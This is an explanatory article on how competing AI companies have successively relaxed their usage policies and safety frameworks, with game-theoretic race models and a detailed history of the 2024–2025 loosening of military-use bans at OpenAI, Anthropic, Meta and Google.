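# Sequential loosening of safety and use restrictions across competing AI companies

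## What counts as loosening a restriction, and when has it spread?

Sequential loosening occurs when several competing AI companies relax the same kind of restriction, one after another. The companies set these restrictions for themselves, covering what customers may do with a model, how long testers examine it before release, and what happens if it proves dangerous. Companies adopted most of them voluntarily and can usually drop them the same way, as several have since 2024. For example, OpenAI ended its complete ban on military use in January 2024, and rivals relaxed their own limits over about the next thirteen months.

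When companies loosen a restriction one after another, each may be responding to a competitor. But a large customer or a new law can also push them all in the same direction, and the dates then fall in much the same order.

Five American developers matter most here. OpenAI makes ChatGPT. Former OpenAI staff founded Anthropic, which makes Claude. Google's AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, builds the Gemini models. The other two are Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, which makes Grok. The five companies compete for many of the same users, business customers and government contracts.

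### Where the restrictions live

The most visible restrictions are in usage policies, the published rules on what customers may do with a company's models. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* bars customers from designing weapons and from tracking people without their consent, among many other things. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) also ban weapons development, and require customers to get OpenAI's approval before using its models for national security or law enforcement. Each company writes its policy alone and can change it at any time. Outsiders have a fair chance of noticing a change because the text is public. Anthropic offers, through its *Trust & Compliance Center*, to email customers about changes, and OpenAI keeps a dated changelog. Learning what changed is harder. OpenAI's entry for 10 January 2024, when it removed its military ban, records only that the company updated the policies "to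 be clearer and provide more service-specific guidance".

A safety framework is a company's published policy linking dangerous model capabilities, such as real help with a biological weapon, to required tests and safeguards. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, introduced the idea in 2023, and its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) lists twelve companies with such a document, including all five above. Most frameworks centre on what the *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls "if-then commitments": if a model reaches a certain level of capability, the company must apply certain protections or hold it back. Companies can also rewrite these documents alone, but no longer in complete privacy. California's SB 53 law, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to follow their own frameworks and to publish any material change, with a justification,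 within thirty days. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires signatories to supply a changelog and to send each update to regulators within five business days.

Companies' own accounts of their revisions are often too incomplete for outsiders to follow what changed. In *Silent Revision*, Zhu (2026) compared successive public versions of all twelve companies' frameworks, commitment by commitment. For eight of the revisions, the company gave some account of what it had changed. Zhu counted 392 substantive changes in those eight, and a reader relying on the company's account could not have identified 252 of them (64%). For 118, the account did not even hint at the general area. Readers could not have identified 70% of the weakened commitments and 52% of the strengthened ones, though the gap nearly closes if vague hints count as disclosure. Zhu coded the changes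 with the help of language models and without a second human coder, so the exact percentages are less reliable than the general pattern.

When OpenAI revised its framework in April 2025, Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at the company, pointed out that it no longer required safety tests of fine-tuned models, which are models given further training for a special purpose. Zhu found no mention of this change in OpenAI's twelve-item list of changes. Fortune (2025) reported Adler's complaint, along with praise from other specialists for the framework's clearer risk categories.

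Customer contracts are much harder to inspect. OpenAI's *Business Terms* make its usage policies part of ordinary business agreements, but an important customer can negotiate. Anthropic reserves the right to tailor its restrictions for certain government customers if it judges the remaining safeguards adequate. OpenAI grants selected partners case-by-case exceptions, and according to its *November 2026 Usage Policies update* (2026), express permissions in existing agreements continue to apply regardless of the new policy. A company can therefore relax restrictions for its largest customer without changing its public policy. Both parties must consent, and the public learns of the change only if one of them discloses it. Sarah Shoker, who led OpenAI's Geopolitics Team for about three years and often gave feedback on its military usage policies, argues in *A Few Observations on AI Companies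 and Their Military Usage Policies* that the companies owe more candour about military work even to their own employees.

Some restrictions aren't written in any document, so a company can loosen them without editing one. For example, a company that has usually given outside testers a month with each new model might give the next group a week. The public may find out from the testers, a journalist, or the system card, which is the report a company publishes with a model to describe its tests, risks and safeguards. Conversely, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) caution in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* that a company might simplify its public document while making its internal process stricter.

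### Loosening and three things that resemble it

A loosening is a change that lets a company do, sell or release something its earlier rule, promise or practice would have stopped or delayed. A tightening is a new or stricter rule, promise or practice. For example, *ChatGPT teen safety* (Constantin, 2026) reported that OpenAI decided in October 2026 to give under-18s less practical information about weapons.

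A change counts as a loosening if it makes something possible, or possible sooner, whether or not the old rule was a good one. OpenAI gives the wish to keep its rules from being "overly restrictive" as one reason for updating them. For example, a hypothetical developer, Halden, forbids customers to use its model for debt collection. In March, Halden deletes the ban and signs up a collection agency. That is a loosening, because in February it would have had to refuse the sale.

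Now suppose Halden's policy bans "military use", a vague phrase, and the company has always let army hospitals use the model to schedule appointments. If it adds a sentence saying that the ban does not cover hospital administration, it has clarified the rule without loosening it. If Halden had been turning army hospitals away, the same sentence would be a loosening. Whether a change in wording loosens a restriction therefore depends on how the company applied the old rule.

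A company's own label also doesn't settle whether a change is a loosening. In its *Usage policy update* (2025), Anthropic reworded its law enforcement rules and stated that what it allowed and prohibited stayed the same, which is clarification in the strict sense. In its *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026), Anthropic described most of the changes as clarifying existing rules, and it added some new controls, for example on Claude's taking physical actions autonomously. But Rijo (2026) reported in *Anthropic bans Claude-built fake sites aimed at gaming AI answers* that the same update ended a blanket ban on personalised vote targeting and took journalism off the list of high-risk uses. Those two changes are loosenings, whatever the update as a whole is called.

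Breaking a rule is different from changing it. Suppose Halden promises outside testers thirty days with every model, then releases one after twelve but leaves the promise on its website. Critics can still hold the company to that promise. If the promise is in a safety framework that SB 53 covers, Halden may also have broken the law, whereas to revise the framework beforehand it would only have had to publish the change and justify it. A company that no longer means to keep a promise therefore has some reason to rewrite it. But if Halden also gives testers only twelve days with each of the next three models, its practice has loosened even though the written promise hasn't changed.

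The hardest case to classify is when a company replaces one safeguard with another. Halden used to have chemists read every suspicious request about toxins, and now relies on an automated filter that stops just as many of the dangerous ones. This would be a loosening only if the filter let more through, and outsiders rarely have the figures to tell. In a real example, recorded in its changelog for November 2022, OpenAI stopped requiring customers to register their applications and turned to a mixture of automated and manual monitoring. This was a loosening in timing, because an application could now go live before OpenAI knew it existed. The changelog does not show whether the monitoring prevented as much harm as registration had.

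Replacement also affects how to read Zhu's study, which classed 230 of 306 changes to existing commitments (75%) as weakening a commitment, removing it or moving it to another document. The 230 include commitments that became stricter in one respect and laxer in another; without them the share is 70%. The 306 exclude 173 commitments that companies added. If they are counted, the 230 make up about 48% of all changes. The 75% figure is a fair description of what happened to existing commitments but a poor one of the revisions as a whole, since some of the new commitments may replace old ones.

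### When one company's change explains another's

Suppose one company loosens a rule in January and a competitor loosens the same kind of rule in June. The loosening has spread if the January change helps to explain the June one. That means that if the first company had kept its rule, the competitor would have kept its own, kept it longer, or loosened it less. The order of the changes alone does not establish this.

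A loosening can spread from one company to another through competitive response or imitation. In a competitive response, the second company loosens its restriction because the first company's change gave it less reason to keep it. Customers may be leaving for the first company, or the restriction may protect fewer people because the first company already sells what the second is withholding. In imitation, the second company loosens its restriction without that pressure. It may have learned from the first company that the public would not much mind, or found the first company's wording convenient.

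The other two explanations involve no spread. In one, a common cause, such as a large customer's demand, puts pressure on several companies at once, and their responses can look like one company following another. In the other, each company had its own reasons and the dates were close by coincidence.

| Explanation | Reasons the company gives | Timing | Internal documents | Companies outside the market |
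|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competitive response | A rival's change, or business lost to it | Soon after the rival's change or the loss | Staff weigh the cost of holding out alone | Most keep their restrictions |
| Imitation | "Industry practice" | After the rival's change becomes known, often in similar words | Staff circulate the rival's text; lost business hardly comes up | Some copy it too |
| Common cause | The customer, law or event | Changes cluster after the outside event, in any order | Staff discuss the outside demand and would meet it anyway | They change if the same pressure reaches them |
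| Coincidence | Something particular to the company | No more clustering than chance would produce | Work began before the rival's change | No pattern |

These kinds of evidence vary widely in strength. Stated reasons are the easiest to find and the easiest for companies to slant. A company that blames a rival is excusing its decision as well as explaining it, and one that wants customers to trust its rules will prefer to call a change a clarification. Shoker believes companies keep their military policies vague to preserve "optionality" for their leaders, under pressures that outsiders mostly cannot see. Sometimes companies give no reason at all, and Zhu found no explanation from xAI for any of its four revisions. Competitor clauses, which make a company's safeguards depend on what rivals do, are stronger evidence because companies write them in advance. They show that a company is ready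 to respond to rivals, but not that it has done so.

A loosening that soon follows another company's is weaker evidence of spread than it looks. In Zhu's collection, seven companies issued nineteen revisions of their safety frameworks between October 2024 and July 2026, nearly one a month. Zhu traced twelve of these in full, and in nine of the twelve, most changes to existing commitments weakened them. At that rate, almost any loosening will come shortly after another company's. The order of events can seldom show that one company was responding to another, though it can rule this out. A company cannot respond to a change that has not happened yet or, more importantly given how much goes unannounced, to one it has not noticed.

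Internal documents would settle the most cases, but they seldom become public. Former employees are the next best source, though what they provide can be limited. Shoker, for example, used only published reporting for her essay.

Companies outside the market can help separate the effects of rivalry from those of broader pressures. Naver, a South Korean company that does most of its business at home, weakened 11 of the 15 existing commitments it changed in its July 2026 revision, by Zhu's count. Competition for American customers is unlikely to explain this, though Naver may have copied American companies. Microsoft, which does compete with the five, made a small change whose origin is clearer. It had promised to discuss improvements to its framework every six months, and in February 2026 it changed this to every twelve. Its changelog attributed the new interval to "regulatory obligations",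 and twelve months is also the longest gap the European code allows between assessments. Because the stated reason matches the outside rule, the evidence favours a common cause, which would not require a rival to have moved first.

The explanations can also combine. Suppose a government department asks four suppliers to drop the same restriction. Three agree, and the department tells the fourth that it will buy from the others. All four faced the same demand, but the fourth company now stands to lose business because its rivals agreed. If it gives in, but would have held out had the other three refused, then the loosening spread to it, even though a common cause started the sequence.

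## Why would one company's loosening lead its rivals to loosen?

A company that keeps a restriction bears the full cost but receives only part of the benefit. Suppose four developers all refuse to let customers use their models to modify dangerous viruses. If one starts to allow it, it collects the fees, while everyone, including the other three developers, shares the added risk of an outbreak. Each developer can reason this way, and if they all act on it, each may end up worse off than if they had all refused. Economists call this a collective action problem, and its best-known form is the two-player prisoner's dilemma.

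By the summer of 2026, people inside the companies were describing their position in these terms. Axios reported in *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) that more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies had signed a petition citing "intense competitive pressure" as the reason no company could slow down alone. According to the online compilation Frontier Voices, Anthropic's chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, had already used the argument in February to explain why the company was dropping a central safety promise. The argument is convenient for anyone defending a loosening, which is a reason to examine it closely.

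The textbook prisoner's dilemma explains why all four developers might loosen their restrictions, but not why one would wait for another. Each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, so each developer would drop its restriction as soon as it saw the benefit, regardless of what its rivals did. For loosening to spread, one company's change has to make the next company's restriction more of a disadvantage, less useful, or easier to abandon.

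### Early versions of the argument

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random level of skill between 0 and µ and chooses a level of safety, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete precautions). The team with the highest score, skill minus safety, builds its AI first. That AI works with probability equal to the winner's s, giving the winner a payoff of 1. Otherwise it causes a disaster, and every team gets 0. A team that loses to a successful rival gets 1 − e, where e is the level of enmity between teams, from 0 (they don't care who wins) to 1 (losing is as bad as a disaster).

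Suppose no team knows its own skill or any other team's. If a team cuts its safety by a small amount, ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ, and winning instead of losing is worth s × e, where s is the team's safety level and e is the enmity between teams. But the team already had a 1/n chance of winning, where n is the number of teams, and if it would have won anyway, the cut only makes a disaster more likely by ε. The gain and the added risk balance when se/µ = 1/n, so each team chooses s = µ/(en), or full safety if that exceeds 1. With µ and e both at 1, two teams choose half safety and the chance of disaster is 50%. Five teams choose one fifth, which raises the chance to 80%. If enmity falls to 0.5, two teams choose full safety, and five teams face a 60% chance of disaster.

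Armstrong and colleagues suggest that teams might reach this point through a "ratchet effect", in which each team trims its precautions slightly and the others respond in kind until nobody gains from going further. This is roughly sequential loosening, although they calculated only the end point and assumed a single race with one winner. They also found that the danger increases when teams know one another's skill. In the example of two teams with µ and e at 1, the chance of disaster rises from one half to two thirds, because a leader who knows a rival is close has more reason to reduce precautions.

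Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), all then at OpenAI, applied the collective action problem to AI companies in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*. Their definition requires that each party gain from defecting given what it expects the others to do, whereas an older one, from the social theorist Jon Elster, requires that it gain "regardless of what others do". A company's choice then depends on how likely it thinks the others are to cooperate and on four payoffs: what it gets if everyone cooperates, if it alone cooperates, if it alone defects, and if everyone defects.

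A rival's loosening can lead a company to loosen just by changing what it expects the rival to do next. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company gets 10 if it and its rival both keep a restriction, 2 if only it does, 8 if only the rival does, and 5 if neither does. It does better to keep the restriction as long as it thinks the rival is more than 60% likely to do the same. If news that the rival has relaxed some other rule lowers that estimate from 70% to 50%, the company does better to loosen, even though it has lost no customers. Askell and colleagues warn that distrust can feed on itself in this way. They also think companies that deal with each other repeatedly have a better chance of cooperating than one-off examples suggest, because each wants to build a reputation and avoid retaliation.

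Competition that weakens a restriction isn't always bad for the public. Askell and colleagues point out that a price war is also a collective action problem for the companies in it, and customers benefit. The law may discourage companies that want to maintain a restriction together. Felstead (2025) argues in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* that fear of antitrust action may deter even cooperation that would clearly reduce risk.

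### An example with four companies

This example, again with invented numbers, shows how a sequence can start and why it may not reverse. The hypothetical developer Halden and three rivals, Orrin, Pask and Quill, all still ban debt collection. The business each turns away is worth $11 million a year to Halden, $7 million to Orrin, $5 million to Pask and $4 million to Quill. Dropping the ban brings a public penalty, in bad press and departing users, that totals $12 million a year and is split equally among the companies that have dropped it.

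At first, no company drops its ban. Halden has the most to gain, but it would bear the whole penalty of 12 for a gain of 11. Then a large collection agency starts looking for a supplier, which raises Halden's gain to 13, so Halden drops its ban. Orrin would now bear only half the penalty, 6, for a gain of 7, so it follows. That lowers the next company's share to 4, which is less than Pask's gain of 5, so Pask follows too. Quill's share would then be 3, which is less than its gain of 4, so it also drops its ban.

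| Company | Value of the banned business | Penalty when it drops the ban | Penalty once all four have dropped it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halden | 11, rising to 13 | 12 | 3 |
| Orrin | 7 | 6 | 3 |
| Pask | 5 | 4 | 3 |
| Quill | 4 | 3 | 3 |

Now the agency goes bankrupt, and Halden's value returns to 11. Every number is back where it began, but nobody restores the ban, because Halden would have to give up 11 to avoid a penalty of 3, and even Quill, which has the least to lose, would have to give up 4.

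Loosening spreads because each company that loosens reduces what the next would lose by doing the same. How far it spreads depends less on the size of the first push than on the gaps between the values the companies place on the business. If Orrin had valued the business at 5.5 instead of 7, it would not have accepted a loss of 6, and Pask and Quill would have kept their restrictions too. Halden would have loosened alone, and it would have restored its ban when the business's value to it fell back to 11.

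The change can be reversed, but reversing it takes a larger penalty than preventing it. At the original values, a penalty of 12 was enough to keep all four bans in place. To bring them back, the penalty has to rise above 16. At 17, Quill's share is 4.25, so it restores its ban. The share for each of the other three then rises to about 5.67, which is too much for Pask, so it restores its ban too. Orrin does the same when its share reaches 8.5, and Halden follows because the full 17 is too much for it alone.

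The most important assumption behind these results is that the companies divide a fixed amount of public anger among themselves. If each company faced its own penalty of 12 whatever the others did, Halden would loosen at 13, tighten again at 11, and nobody would follow. The example also assumes that the business is worth the same to each company however many others enter. If all four were competing for the same few collection agencies, later entrants would gain less and the sequence might stop early. But if a company that held out also began to lose its existing customers, the sequence would go faster.

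Halden also fails to look ahead. If it had foreseen that the others would follow and that its penalty would soon shrink to 3, it would have dropped the ban at 11, without waiting for the agency. Restrictions survive here partly because no company can count on being followed. A single customer that approached all four at once could remove that doubt. If each company expected the others to agree, all four would loosen at the original values, and the customer would be a common cause of the loosening, acting through the companies' expectations of one another.

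So far all four companies come out ahead, because the harm falls on the people the debt collectors pursue. Now suppose each loosening also leaves all four companies 0.6 worse off, perhaps because it makes a harsh new law more likely. The companies still drop their bans in the same order, and Halden and Orrin still come out ahead. But Pask ends up 0.4 worse off than if no company had dropped its ban, and Quill 1.4 worse off. Quill still drops its ban because holding out alone would leave it 1.8 worse off.

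Experiments can test whether people respond to a rival's risk-taking in this way. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) paired participants, who chose between Safe and Unsafe development each round. An Unsafe choice moved a player forward one and a half steps instead of one and paid more immediately, but it raised that player's own risk of a setback at the end. The results did not support the preregistered hypotheses. Players chose Unsafe about as often when the maximum risk was 90% as when it was 60%, and their general appetite for risk did not predict their choices.

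Fernández Domingos and Han then explored the data and found that players were more likely to choose Unsafe just after their opponent had done so. This held in every version of their analysis. Being behind also seemed to encourage Unsafe play, but that result was less stable and lost statistical significance when the researchers excluded first-round choices. Because the finding emerged only after the planned tests had failed, it needs to be replicated. The players were also individuals who risked only their own winnings, so the experiment provides little evidence about how a company treats a danger it shares with others.

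### Gan's model of a race

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, tried to estimate how much faster companies would go in a race than under a rule that bound them all. Gan modelled three equal companies, each choosing what share of its computing power to devote to making models more capable. The period runs from a model that automates machine-learning engineering to one that surpasses human scientists in every field. Arriving early improves a company's chance of winning a commercial prize. A one-year head start over two rivals that are level with each other raises that chance from a third to 55%. But a catastrophe at any of the three companies destroys what all of them stand to gain.

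Gan calculated how much danger a further month's delay must remove before a company will accept it. For a racing company, this threshold is Nr + κ(N − 1)π, where N is the number of companies, r is the monthly loss from waiting, κ measures how strongly a head start improves the odds of winning, and π is the prize's share of everything the industry stands to gain. With Gan's figures, the threshold is 8.3% a month, where 1% means that a month's delay lowers the total hazard over the period by 0.01. Of this, 0.25 points come from waiting itself, 0.5 from each company ignoring the danger its speed creates for the other two, and 7.5 from the contest for the prize. Under a common rule, only the 0.25 remains, because a delay that applies to everyone doesn't change any company's position in the race.

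| Case | Computing power spent on capabilities | Length of the period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three companies race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| One company holds back alone | 0.06%; its rivals 35% | Differs by company | 57% |
| No reward for arriving early | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| A common rule binds all three | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

One company's restraint therefore reduces risk, but only by 27% as much as the same restraint would if it bound all three. More competitors make the race faster. Two companies would take almost 28 months, while four would take less than 15 and face an 81% chance of catastrophe.

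These inputs are illustrative. Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan also assumed that racing companies use half their computing power for capabilities, and set the strength of the contest to make this their best choice. The first row of the table is therefore mostly an assumption, and the other rows follow from it. If the chance of catastrophe in a race is 25% instead, a common rule lowers it to 3.8%, a much smaller drop in percentage points. If the period at full speed is shorter than about 13 months, using half their computing power for capabilities is never the companies' best choice, however strong the contest.

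The model concerns speed, not use restrictions. It is most relevant to promises to pause and to long testing before release, and barely relevant to whether a company sells to the military. Gan expects the White House accord of September 2026 not to slow the race because it sets no limit on speed. Even on speed, the model supports the collective action problem more strongly than the idea that loosening spreads from one company to another. When companies are moving at nearly equal speeds, a rival responds to one company's small slowdown by slowing too if the prize is large compared with its other stakes, and by speeding up if the prize is small. At Gan's chosen values, the two effects cancel and rivals do not respond to small changes. They race because the prize rewards speed, and would do so even if nobody had gone first.

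### The case that safety pays

In Gan's model, companies earn nothing from customers during the race, so the model omits the main argument against a race to the bottom. Askell and colleagues set out that argument before giving their own. Buyers will pay more for a product if they can tell it is safer. A company whose product causes harm may lose its reputation, face lawsuits and bring on stricter regulation. Its staff may also care about what they build, as employees at technology companies have shown. If these incentives are large enough, a rival's loosening could strengthen a careful company's position, since customers and recruits who value caution would have fewer alternatives.

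Being first may also be worth less than the racing models assume. Askell and colleagues note that a company entering a market later can learn from the leader's research and see how regulators react before committing. They say their own analysis covers the more pessimistic cases, where being early brings at least a moderate advantage.

Competition can even raise spending on safety. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models one provider of a language model and several firms that build competing products on it, such as travel agencies with chatbots. An agency bears a cost when its chatbot gives a customer bad legal advice about cancelling a booking, so an agency with a safer chatbot has lower costs and can take business from the others. As a result, the agencies spend more on safety than would maximise the industry's total profit. The provider, however, may spend too little,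 because its safety work benefits every agency and it cannot collect the full value from them. Leading AI companies are in the provider's position when they sell access to their models. Tsoy's main model has only one provider, so it does not cover rivalry between providers, and it leaves out catastrophic risks.

For catastrophic risks, fear of disaster may restrain companies even without pressure from customers. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) modelled two firms that can speed up or pause at any time, while safety knowledge advances at a fixed rate. If the leading firm gets too far ahead of that knowledge, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. When the danger is low, the firms race. When it is high, only restraint is stable. At intermediate levels, either can last, much as all four bans in the debt-collection example can stand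 or fall at the same values, and each firm may hold back because it knows that the other would respond to a speed-up by speeding up too.

Fudenberg and Koh also found that restraint is harder to sustain when firms can hide their progress, because a firm that abandons restraint can build a longer lead before its rival reacts. Armstrong and colleagues concluded nearly the opposite about information, but in their model teams choose a level of safety once and cannot respond to one another. Since AI companies watch one another and can change course, Fudenberg and Koh's model seems closer to their situation. It also suggests that unannounced loosening does further damage by making promises of restraint harder to believe.

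These incentives for caution have limits. Most buyers cannot judge how safe an advanced model is, and a company cannot pay for a disaster that costs more than it owns. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that many possible harms fall on third parties, such as people who appear in fake intimate images, and that a company that delays a release for more testing may lose customers to a less careful rival. Askell and colleagues recount, for example, that Microsoft called in 2018 for regulation requiring companies to reduce the risks of facial recognition, a technology whose misuse mostly harms people who never bought it.

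Use restrictions are even harder to defend on commercial grounds. Customers will pay for safety that protects them, but a ban on tracking people without their consent protects other people from the customer. The customers most affected by the ban want it gone, so any commercial incentive to keep it has to come from other customers who approve of it, employees who would leave without it, or courts that make the harm expensive for the company.

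## How did the bans on military use fall between 2024 and early 2025?

Four of the five companies relaxed their limits on military work between January 2024 and February 2025, though their earlier policies differed. OpenAI and Meta had each published a general ban on military use. OpenAI deleted its ban, while Meta kept the text and exempted the American government. Anthropic had never barred military customers, though it banned weapons work and a few other military uses. Google had promised in a single document both not to build weapons and to keep working with the armed forces.

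Press accounts tended to make the starting point look more uniform than it was. In *The new 'land grab' for AI companies*, Hays (2024) wrote that internet companies had "until very recently" treated defence work as taboo, although Hays noted how much room Google's promise left for such work. But Microsoft, the biggest investor in OpenAI, and Amazon, the biggest in Anthropic, were already large defence suppliers.

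### What the companies had ruled out

Google made the oldest of these promises in June 2018, when it published its AI Principles. Its staff were protesting against Project Maven, a Pentagon drone-footage contract that Google had just decided not to renew. The principles listed seven aims and four kinds of application that Google would not pursue. Two of the four were weapons, or anything else "whose principal purpose or implementation is to cause or directly facilitate injury", and surveillance "violating internationally accepted norms". The other two were technologies likely to do overall harm, unless the benefits substantially outweighed the risks, and technologies whose purpose conflicted with international law or human rights.

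Google then listed military work it would continue, including cybersecurity, training, recruitment, and search and rescue. Kelleher (2018) criticized the pledge as vague in *Google Makes a Vague Pledge to Limit Work on Artificial Intelligence*. What the pledge ruled out depended largely on the phrase "principal purpose". Software that picks out vehicles in drone footage can help an army choose targets, yet its maker can say that its main purpose is analysis. Google had defended its Maven software as "non-offensive", which Shoker, the former OpenAI researcher, dismisses as a "comms stunt". According to Hays, Google had made a broader commitment when it bought DeepMind in 2014, promising never to use that company's technology for military purposes.

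The rules for customers also varied. *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* (Klyman, 2024) compared the policies of 30 developers in April 2024, three months after OpenAI's change. Only six explicitly banned weapons-related content: Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, the French company Mistral, the image-model developer Stability AI and the non-profit Allen Institute for AI. Google's weapons pledge limited what Google itself would design and deploy, but the company had no matching explicit ban for customers.

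The loosening took six steps. Four were changes to a company's own rules, and the other two were deals with defence contractors.

| Date | Company | What became allowed | What stayed banned | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 January 2024 | OpenAI | Military uses that do not involve weapons or harm | Developing or using weapons, injuring people, destroying property | Clearer rules, and room for national security work such as cybersecurity |
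| June 2024 | Anthropic | Foreign intelligence analysis by selected agencies | Designing or using weapons, disinformation, censorship, malicious cyber operations | Beneficial uses suited to agencies' missions and legal powers |
| 4 November 2024 | Meta | Use of Llama by US agencies and their contractors, including for defence | Military use by anyone without an exemption | American security, and keeping American open models ahead of China's |
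| 7 November 2024 | Anthropic, with Palantir and Amazon | Access to Claude on classified systems for intelligence and defence agencies | As in June | Faster analysis and better-informed decisions |
| 4 December 2024 | OpenAI, with Anduril | Use of OpenAI's models in anti-drone systems | Developing or using weapons, at least on paper | Protecting US and allied troops |
| 4 February 2025 | Google | Weapons and surveillance work that its pledges had ruled out | Work inconsistent with international law and human rights principles | Global competition, in which democracies should lead |

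### OpenAI's deletion and Anthropic's exceptions

Until 10 January 2024, OpenAI banned "activity that has high risk of physical harm", and its examples included "weapons development" and "military and warfare". OpenAI then replaced this with a rule not to "use our service to harm yourself or others", which gave "develop or use weapons" as an example but did not mention the military. The Intercept's *OpenAI Quietly Deletes Ban on Using ChatGPT for “Military and Warfare”* (2024) made the change widely known two days later.

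OpenAI spokesperson Niko Felix first told The Intercept that the company wanted universal principles that were easy to remember. In a later email, Felix added that OpenAI wanted to pursue some national security work, such as cybersecurity tools with DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. Verdict printed more of the statement, in which OpenAI said the old policy left unclear whether "military" covered such projects. The Washington Times (2024) reported more bluntly that OpenAI had rewritten its rules so that its work with the Defense Department could go ahead.

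OpenAI was already working with DARPA when it gave this explanation, so the change may have clarified the rules for that project, but it loosened them for much of what followed. In August, Microsoft and Palantir, a data company with large military contracts, agreed to supply AI services built around OpenAI's GPT-4 to defence and intelligence agencies in classified settings. By October, OpenAI had also partnered with Carahsoft, a contractor that helps companies sell to the government, to seek Pentagon business. Lazzaro (2024) observed in *OpenAI is quietly pitching its products to the U.S. military* that the company was now seeking out uses it had forbidden a year earlier.

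It is less clear how strictly OpenAI had applied the ban. In 2023 the company would not tell The Intercept whether it would enforce the ban, and American military personnel seem to have been using ChatGPT for paperwork already. Even so, the explicit ban gave critics a rule to hold the company to. Heidy Khlaaf, an engineer who had written with OpenAI researchers about military risks, told The Intercept that the new text emphasized legality instead of safety, and much of warfare is legal. She also feared that the models' errors and biases would lead to more civilian deaths. Lucy Suchman, an anthropologist of technology, predicted that OpenAI could now support military operations as long as its part of the system wasn't itself a weapon. She thought that distinction was disingenuous because command and control systems are part of how weapons work.

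Anthropic's restrictions on military use were narrower to begin with. Its *Acceptable Use Policy* (2023) barred customers from using Claude to "design, market, help distribute or utilize weapons". It also barred businesses from covertly tracking people, a category in which Anthropic included "battlefield management applications". It did not bar an army from using Claude to summarise training manuals.

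Anthropic's policy of 6 June 2024 introduced the clause that lets the company tailor its restrictions in contracts with certain government customers. *Expanding access to Claude for government* set out the first exceptions. Selected agencies could use Claude for legally authorised foreign intelligence analysis, such as exposing sabotage campaigns or giving early warning of military activity. Anthropic hoped such warnings would open "a window for diplomacy". The exceptions covered only models at level 2 of the risk scale in Anthropic's safety framework.

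Anthropic also reworded the weapons ban that June. The new text covered customers who "produce, modify, design, market, or distribute weapons". This added two verbs and dropped "utilize". Read literally, the general policy no longer barred anyone from using a weapon with Claude's help. But Anthropic's announcement listed "the design or use of weapons" among the restrictions that remained, which suggests that the company did not intend to loosen the ban.

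### Meta's exemption for the American government

Meta's ban on military use was, on paper, the broadest of the four companies' restrictions, and Meta never deleted it. The *Llama 2 Acceptable Use Policy* barred uses related to "Military, warfare, nuclear industries or applications, espionage", and the Llama 3 policy and the 2025 Llama 4 policy contain the same words. However, on 4 November 2024 Meta changed who had to follow the ban.

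Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, announced that American agencies and their contractors could use Llama for defence and national security. *Open Source AI Can Help America Lead in AI* (Clegg, 2024) named fourteen partner companies, including Lockheed Martin, Palantir and the weapons maker Anduril. Some of the work was mundane, such as Oracle's use of Llama to help technicians diagnose aircraft faults. But Scale AI's work was clearly military, as it was adapting the model to plan operations and identify adversaries' weaknesses. Engadget's *Meta opens its Llama AI models to government agencies for national security* reported that Meta was offering similar access to Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand.

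Clegg's main argument was that the world would settle on some open model as its standard foundation, whether or not the United States took part, and that this model should be American instead of Chinese. According to Fortune (2024), Meta also wanted people to accept its own version of open-source AI as the right one.

Meta had another reason to talk about patriotism that week, because Reuters had just reported that researchers with close ties to the Chinese military had built a chatbot, ChatBIT, on Llama 2. They intended it to analyse military data and support operational decisions, according to heise online's *Meta's Llama is used for military purposes*. Gizmodo's *Meta Wants You to Know It Really Loves America* connected the Reuters report to Meta's lifting of its ban. Anyone can download Llama and run it on their own computers, where, as Klyman had noted, a developer can hardly enforce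 its rules. Meta's ban had therefore restrained law-abiding American contractors without stopping the Chinese researchers. This would have been a strong argument for lifting the ban, but Clegg did not make it or mention the reports.

The reports may have influenced when Meta announced the exemption, but they are unlikely to be the reason for it. Lockheed Martin had built Llama into its systems before the announcement, and Meta could hardly have arranged fourteen partnerships in the few days after the Reuters story.

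### The deals with Palantir and Anduril

Three days after Meta's announcement, Anthropic and Palantir said they would work with Amazon to give American intelligence and defence agencies access to Claude. The agencies would use it through Palantir's software on a system cleared for data up to "secret", one level below top secret. The companies expected Claude to process large amounts of data, find patterns and help officials decide quickly, with the officials still making the decisions. They mentioned no new exceptions to Anthropic's policy.

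In *Anthropic teams up with Palantir and AWS to sell AI*, a critic on the Effective Altruism Forum doubted that the existing limits would hold, arguing that Anthropic could not guarantee how agencies would use Claude on Amazon's hardware, which it did not control and could not inspect. Anthropic had also promised to weigh an agency's willingness "to engage in ongoing dialogue" when tailoring its restrictions. The critic thought this was lip service without a proven way to judge that willingness.

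OpenAI's partnership with Anduril came closer to combat. According to the announcement, reproduced in ASDNews' *Anduril Partners with OpenAI to Advance US AI Leadership* (2024), the companies wanted to help American and allied forces "detect, assess and respond to potentially lethal aerial threats". Axios' *OpenAI, Anduril partner on AI drone-defense plan* (2024) reported that they would train OpenAI's models on Anduril's data about drones. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Partners With Anduril to Build AI for Anti-Drone Systems* (2024) called the deal OpenAI's biggest move into defence so far.

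OpenAI still had a rule against developing or using weapons. It could reconcile the deal with that rule by not counting an anti-drone system as a weapon, or by treating its model as separate from the system around it. Suchman had predicted something close to this in January.

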